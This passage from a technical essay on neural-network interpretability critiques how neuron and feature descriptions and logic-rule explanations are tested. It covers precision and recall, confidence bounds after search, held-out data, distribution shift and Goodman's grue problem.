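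Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated the descriptions as two-way rules. They counted any activation above zero as firing, and sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. To test whether a neuron fires on everything that fits its description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. To test whether it fires on anything else, they searched a large corpus for text on which it fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fits the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

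On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their descriptions (the precision), and 50% of the inputs they fired on fit the descriptions (the recall). A neuron described as detecting days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. A neuron described as detecting four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

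A threshold above zero may be more appropriate for descriptions based on strong activations, and it might well raise the recall by removing weak activations that have nothing to do with the description. But it could not raise the precision on the same inputs, because a neuron can't fire on more of them when the threshold is higher. At least a third of the inputs that should activate these neurons would still fail to do so.

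Huang and colleagues use a simple case to explain why descriptions with such high scores do so badly. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the predictions are wrong, but this shows up in the ten passages only if one of the five random ones contains "2001". If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about one in 2,000. Writing new inputs from the description avoids the problem, because half of them will contain "2001".

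Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses neurons for the concepts their descriptions name. In their example, the network completes "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron's activation replaced by the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They did this with groups of neurons in tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing the neurons whose activations best matched the relevant words worked much better than either. Replacing the activation of a single neuron did not change the network's behaviour in any of the tasks.

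These replacements test a different claim from the two-way rule. A neuron could fire on every date and nothing else, and its description would be correct even if the neuron had no effect on the rest of the network. Someone who wants to edit how a model handles dates also needs to know that the neuron has such an effect.

Vague wording makes some descriptions hard to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron doesn't fire on pasta, that might be a counterexample, or pasta might not count as a related food. Huang and colleagues conclude that a formal language may be a better medium for explanations. They also doubt that single neurons are the right thing to explain, and later research has taken up that doubt.

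### Rules for attention features

Many researchers now describe features instead of neurons. A feature here is a direction in the network's activations that a sparse autoencoder has found. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, but they still mostly name features by reading the inputs that activate them most.

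Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive the description from the weights instead. They study attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier words to the current one. A head divides its attention among the words so far, and each word then affects the output according to the attention it receives. For a given output feature, two numbers therefore matter: how much a feature of the current word draws attention to a feature of an earlier word, and how much attending to the earlier feature raises or lowers the output. Friedman and colleagues use these numbers to find three kinds of rule:

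- A skip-gram rule activates the feature when one item appears somewhere before another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses the feature. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" works against "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

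The strongest examples are especially bad at revealing absence rules. In GPT-2 small, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and lowers the activation. Addresses with "twitter" are therefore unlikely to be among the strongest examples, and a reader of those examples would describe the feature as "web addresses" and miss the exception. Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of such distractors by adding them to the start of texts that normally activated a feature. The activation fell further with each added copy.

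The paper reports in one place that over a fourth of first-layer features have distractors, and in another that over a third do. Distractors are more common in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a feature's skip-gram rule also contain its distractor.

Friedman and colleagues predict that a feature is active when any of its skip-gram rules matches. They report that about 100 rules describe most features well. They show precision and recall only as curves, which improve as they add rules and are generally worse in later layers. Choosing rules by their measured effect on some training texts gives higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision, than choosing them by the weights alone.

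The rules were tested on texts that had not been used to select them, which is better than scoring a formula on the data used to find it. But the positive cases were the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and the negative cases were an equal number of random texts in which the feature was inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision, since random texts seldom resemble the positive ones. Using equal numbers also makes precision look higher than it would be for a feature that is rarely active. Rules that catch 90% of active cases and give a false alarm on 10% of inactive ones have a precision of 90% if half of the cases are active, but about 8% if one in a hundred is.

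A better test would include weaker activations and texts that nearly match the rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest testing the weaker activations, and note that Bricken and colleagues had already done so in 2023. Bricken and colleagues divided activations into bands by strength and scored descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features within each band. A score for each band would show whether the description "web addresses" holds for ordinary activations or only for the strongest.

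### Rules first, names afterwards

The concepts in Con_spec have names before anyone writes a rule. Two methods from 2025 instead treat neurons as true-or-false predicates, build a rule from them, and only then look for words to describe each predicate.

In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested the first method on a 66-million-weight language model that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each emotion, they chose the 15 neurons in a layer that best separated its tweets from the others, and set a threshold for each neuron. They joined the firing patterns of that emotion's tweets with "or", as Logic Explained Networks do with concepts. A decision tree then shortened the result to rules with about five conditions.

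The rules for the sixth and last layer were 80.58% accurate, almost the same as the model's 80.59%, while those for the first layer reached only 38.92%. The match in the last layer is impressive, but both figures measure agreement with the true labels. If the rules and the model made their mistakes on different tweets, they could disagree on nearly 39% of them, so the rules' fidelity to the model might be much lower than the accuracies suggest. The last layer is also easier to describe with rules because the model has mostly separated the emotions by then.

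To name the predicates, Geng and colleagues hide one word of a tweet at a time and see whether a rule that was true becomes false. For the main sadness rule in the last layer, the words that mattered included "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare". Each test shows that a word mattered in one tweet, not that the rule is true of every tweet containing it. The ten most important words reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.499 for sadness, compared with 0.297 for a standard emotion dictionary. The words still seem to capture much less than the neurons do, but the results for words and neurons use different measures, so they don't show exactly how much is lost by translating the neurons into words.

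VisionLogic, from the same group, applies the idea to four image networks. In *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that rules requiring an exact pattern of neurons fit the training images but could generalise poorly. They therefore rank each class's predicates by how often each is true, and choose the class whose ranking best fits the predicates that are true of a new image. On 50,000 held-out images, the chosen class matched the network's output 62% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 70% to 72% for the other three networks. The ResNet's explanations averaged 9.5 predicates per image, which is few enough to read, but the average of 567 per class is too many.

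To name a predicate, Geng and colleagues again start from single images. They cover parts of an image with random noise until they find a small region whose removal makes the predicate false. They also check that the predicate is true when everything except this region is noise. Human annotators then compare such regions from several images and decide what they have in common. These tests give stronger evidence than noticing that a neuron often fires when a concept is present, but they cover only the images someone chose.

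Their own examples include a name that is too broad and one that is too narrow. One predicate of the ResNet responds to a squirrel's tail, but becomes false when they move the tail to another part of the picture. Another responds to the ears of a fox, but also to the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. The name doesn't change how often a rule for "fox" that contains this predicate agrees with the network, but readers who call the predicate "fox's ears" won't expect it to be true of a steeple.

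## How far a rule without counterexamples can be trusted on new inputs

"Fox's ears" is a poor name for a predicate that also holds for a picture of a steeple, but people only discover this if they run that picture through the network. Most of the rules in the earlier sections have the same weakness, because people check them on some inputs and want to use them on others.

| | Domain B | Way of checking | Exceptions allowed |
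|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Variants of one input | Random sampling | Up to 5% |
| Logic Explained Networks | All combinations of concepts | Counting on held-out data | None in the formula, some in practice |
| Covering formulas | Images the network assigns to a class | Counting on a dataset | None on the images used to build the formula |
| Con_spec | A test set or a box of activations | Counting or a solver | None |
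| Logic Tensor Networks | A list of examples | Averaging truth values | Any number, but each lowers the truth value |
| Space explanations | The whole input space | Proof | None |
| Neuron descriptions | Usually unstated | Reading the strongest examples | Usually unstated |

Only a proof can guarantee the network's output on an untested input. A space explanation has such a proof, so the output is certain for any new patient whose values satisfy it, but it gives no information about other patients. With the other methods, the checked inputs only provide evidence about unchecked ones, and the strength of that evidence depends mainly on how many inputs actually tested the rule.

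### Twelve tests and three hundred

Suppose a rule applies to $n$ of the checked inputs and has no counterexample among them. Let $p$ be its exception rate, which is the share of all applicable inputs from the same source that don't get the rule's output. (The rule's precision is then $1 - p$.) If the checked inputs are independent random draws from that source, each one agrees with the rule with probability $1 - p$, and all $n$ agree with probability $(1 - p)^n$. A high exception rate would make a perfect record unlikely, so we can rule out any $p$ that gives it less than a 5% chance. The highest exception rate left is the one for which $(1 - p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

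$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 95% confidence, the exception rate is at most about 1% for $n = 300$ and 22% for $n = 12$. For large $n$, this upper bound is close to $3/n$, so halving it takes twice as many inputs. The bound never reaches zero, so no number of random tests can establish that a rule holds for every input.

In the invented example with 300 images, "wheels and text → truck" was right 12 times out of 12, and "wheels and metallic → truck" was right 57 times out of 60. The usual two-sided 95% interval for the metal rule's precision runs from about 86% to 99%. If we calculate only a 95% lower limit, as we did for the text rule, precision is at least 88% for the metal rule and at least 78% for the text rule. The metal rule therefore has the better guarantee, despite its three known failures. The text rule would need to be right 23 times out of 23 to match it.

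The rule about text may still be the better of the two, because it may have no exceptions, while the rule about metal certainly has some. But a rule with a true precision of 95% has a 54% chance of passing twelve tests in a row, so twelve passes aren't enough to show that the rule about text is more precise than that.

This calculation requires the number of inputs the rule applies to, which a truth value from a Logic Tensor Network doesn't include. The value could be 1 whether the rule applied to twelve inputs or twelve thousand.

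### When a search picked the rule

So far we have assumed that someone chose the rule before looking at the data. Most methods search through many candidates and keep one that fits. Suppose a search tries 10,000 rules that each apply to twelve images, and every rule has an exception rate of 30%. Each has a 1.4% chance of holding on all twelve images ($0.7^{12} = 0.014$), so about 138 of them will have no counterexamples. The search will return one of these, and it will be wrong on about 30% of the new images it applies to.

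A simple correction uses the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Call a candidate bad if its exception rate is above some value $\varepsilon$. Any particular bad candidate passes $n$ tests with probability at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. If there are $M$ candidates, at most $M$ of them are bad, so the probability that any bad one passes is at most $M(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

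$$\varepsilon = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{M}\right)^{1/n}$$

| Number of candidates | Bound for $n = 12$ | Bound for $n = 300$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rule chosen in advance) | 22% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 4% |
| 387 million | 85% | 7% |

In the last row, $M$ is the number of ways to require, forbid or ignore each of RIVAL10's 18 attributes ($3^{18}$). Even a search this large loosens the bound only slightly if the rule applies to 300 images, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $M$. If the rule applies to twelve images, finding no counterexamples after either search is almost no evidence that it will hold on new inputs.

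$M$ has to include every rule the search could have returned, not only those it tried. A beam search uses the data to choose which rules to try next, so the untried rules were candidates too. But the correction is usually larger than necessary. "Wheels and metallic" and "wheels, metallic and no feathers" apply to nearly the same images and tend to pass or fail together, but the union bound adds up their risks as if they were separate. The 64% figure is therefore an upper limit, and the real exception rate may be much lower.

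Held-out data remove the need for the correction. A rule chosen from 10,000 candidates may have no counterexamples only by luck, but that luck doesn't carry over to images that weren't used in the search. Only one rule is tested on the new images, so $M$ is 1 and the first formula applies again. This is usually worth the loss of data. If half of the images are used for the search and half for the test, the bound is 39% for a rule that applies to twelve images in total and 2% for one that applies to 300, compared with 64% and 4% without the split. By these formulas, holding back half of the data gives a better bound whenever there are more than 20 candidates. But testing 20 rules on the held-out data and keeping one that passes is a second search, with $M = 20$.

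This difference matters when comparing the earlier results, because the fidelity figures for Logic Explained Networks come from held-out data, while Mu and Andreas scored their neuron formulas on the same images they had used to find them.

If too few inputs test a rule, one can also generate more, since the network can label any input. Fossemò and colleagues use a network's outputs on sampled inputs instead of the original training data, which may not be available. Anchors uses the network's outputs on variants of one input. Sampling can easily produce 300 or 30,000 inputs to which a rule applies, but the bound holds only for inputs drawn by the same sampling procedure.

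### Inputs from another source

All of these bounds assume that the checked inputs and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source. Frames from one video are not independent, so 300 frames of the same lorry may provide little more evidence than a single photograph. None of the bounds apply to neuron descriptions based on the ten inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, because those inputs are not a random sample.

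A low exception rate can hide a complete failure on one kind of input. Suppose 1% of the applicable photographs show trucks at night, and the rule fails on all of them and on nothing else. A random sample of 300 tests still has a 5% chance of including no night photograph. Even if the rule passes and the 1% bound is correct, the rule is useless to someone who drives only at night. If no kind of input is more than $k$ times as common in the new source as in the old one, the exception rate can't rise by more than a factor of $k$. This limit doesn't apply to kinds of input that the old source never produced.

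Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured such failures in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, assuming that the simplified version behaves like the original. This assumption is a universal claim that the two give the same output for every input in B.

Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to choose the right closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. One attention head in the network finds the matching opening bracket by comparing lists of 32 numbers. The researchers simplified the network by reducing these lists to the few directions that accounted for most of the variation in 1,000 training strings. With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings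 whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave a different answer. It seemed to retain whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lose finer information about depth.

Friedman and colleagues call the familiar patterns "in-distribution", which is a little misleading. The test strings with these patterns had at most 30 brackets and were much shorter than the training strings. According to an appendix, almost all newly sampled strings from the training source had new patterns, and results on them were nearly identical to those on the long strings with new patterns. A random sample from the original source would therefore have exposed the problem. It is easy to check a rule on an unrepresentative sample without noticing, and this part of the experiment shows the danger of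 doing so.

The test on deeper nesting does involve a new source, since no training string went beyond ten levels. The original network was about 75% accurate there. With eight directions, the simplified network did worse at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Another simplification, which made the attention head consider only its highest-scoring bracket, matched the original closely on every test set except the one with deeper nesting. It was slightly more accurate there, so anyone who studied it would have overestimated the original network. This second simplification was not fitted to any data, so a poor choice of sample can't explain the difference.

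The researchers found a similar gap in larger networks that they had trained to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases that the original got right. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that helps to repeat a word from earlier in the code. When they simplified it, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, and there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting. A new source doesn't always break a claim, then, and it may be hard to guess in advance which change will. (The study covered only small networks and simplified one component at a time, so it doesn't show how large the gaps would be in current language models.)

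A later experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests one reason for these failures. A small network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two directions with the most variation preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept. If all the checked inputs depend only on the easy feature, a simplified network with two directions will pass every test, however many inputs are checked, even though it performs at chance on the hard feature.

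### Green, grue and the choice of concepts

Two rules can fit all the observations made so far and still give different predictions for new cases. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) shows how easy it is to construct such a pair. Choose a future time t, and call a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald found to be green before t is also grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the rules predict different colors for an emerald first examined after t. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the problem shows that induction requires a distinction between predicates that we can project onto new cases and those that we can't.

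Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition mentions a time depends on the words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" applies to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a time. The philosopher Richard Swinburne objected that we can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but we need the date to tell whether it is grue. Goodman's own solution was to prefer predicates that people have often used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution is also inadequate.

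Goodman's argument is consistent with the confidence bounds. If two descriptions of a network agree on 300 random images, the first formula implies they disagree on at most about 1% of images from the same source. The bound doesn't cover emeralds examined after t, because a sample collected before t can't include any. Two rules with the same record can therefore differ widely on inputs from a new source, and the record gives no reason to prefer either one.

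With image networks, this problem can arise even with ordinary predicates. Suppose "fox's ears" and "triangles near the top" are true of exactly the same checked photographs. The rules "if there are fox's ears, the output is 'fox'" and "if there are triangles near the top, the output is 'fox'" then have the same precision, coverage and confidence bound, but only the second applies to a photograph of a steeple. If the vocabulary contains "ears" but not "triangles", nobody can write down the second rule, and the first will look like the only explanation.

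Swinburne's test doesn't help here, since we can see both ears and triangles without knowing when someone took the photograph. Entrenchment favours "ears" because people have used the word successfully in predictions about animals. That success is some reason to keep using it for animals, but it is much weaker evidence about the network, which never learned our word and whose internal features may not match our concepts. It is more useful to find or make pictures for which the two rules give different answers, such as steeples and foxes with hidden ears.

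Canizales and colleagues show how much an explanation can depend on the tools used to produce it. They applied three methods of erasing concepts to the same group of photographs, all correctly classified as cars by a single ResNet18, and looked for small sets of concepts whose removal changed the network's output. With one method, the most common set was "wheel" and "barrier", which changed the output for 89% of the photographs. With another, it was "civic" (presumably the car model), which worked for 47%. With the third, it was a set of six concepts, including "flight", "animal" and "farm", which worked for only 19%.

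They also chose the vocabulary, starting with about 13,000 common words from image captions, reducing them to 1,500, and keeping the 150 to 300 with the strongest average activation for each network. To decide how many were enough, they erased all the concepts at once and counted how often the output changed. For CLIP, erasing 50 concepts changed fewer than half of the outputs under two of the three methods, while erasing 150 changed at least three quarters under all three. This is a sensible way to detect a vocabulary that is too small, but it is less useful for detecting the wrong words, because erasing almost any 150 concepts might remove enough of a 512-number embedding to change the output.

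### Agreement between two halves

Canizales and colleagues also tested whether their explanations carry over to other images. They took a group of images with the same behaviour, such as correctly classified cars, and split it at random into two halves. They listed the most frequent explanations in each half, varying the list length from one to five, and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of five share four explanations, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Groups had up to 700 images, but groups of misclassified images usually had fewer than 100, so each half had fewer than 50.

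The paper shows the scores only as bar charts and concludes that the most frequent explanations are stable "in most cases", though some scores were zero. Scores tended to rise as the lists grew from one explanation to five, and the results for cars help explain why. Under one erasure method, the three most common sufficient explanations for cars applied to 88%, 86% and 85% of the images. A random split can easily change which of them comes first, and when each list has only one explanation, that change reduces the score from 1 to 0.

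Canizales and colleagues argue that high agreement between the halves is very unlikely to arise by chance, since there are thousands of possible explanations. But this is evidence only against each half having produced its explanations at random. An explanation that applies to 88% of 700 images will almost always apply to between 85% and 91% of each random half, whether or not it describes the network correctly. Agreement therefore shows that the sample is large enough to identify the common explanations, which is a useful result, but a much weaker one than the paper's description of them as "general, universal explanations".

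The two halves use the same vocabulary, erasure method and translation into CLIP's space, so errors in any of these can affect both. For example, if the translation confuses two concepts, it will do so in both halves. One of the paper's search methods also tests each explanation it finds for one image on the rest of the group. Unless this step runs separately in each half, some of the agreement between the halves will come from the search method itself.

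A second test in the paper, which mixes groups with different behaviours, better shows whether the explanations are specific to one behaviour. Individual explanations applied to a much smaller share of the mixed images than of their original group, which would not have happened if they fitted every kind of image equally well. However, the mixed groups still came from the same datasets, so this test doesn't cover a new source either.

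The strongest examples for BERT's neuron 221 changed with the dataset, which shows why it matters to test a description on text from a new source. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had split their first Wikipedia collection at random, they would probably have found the same pattern in both halves, but the description would still have failed on the novels.
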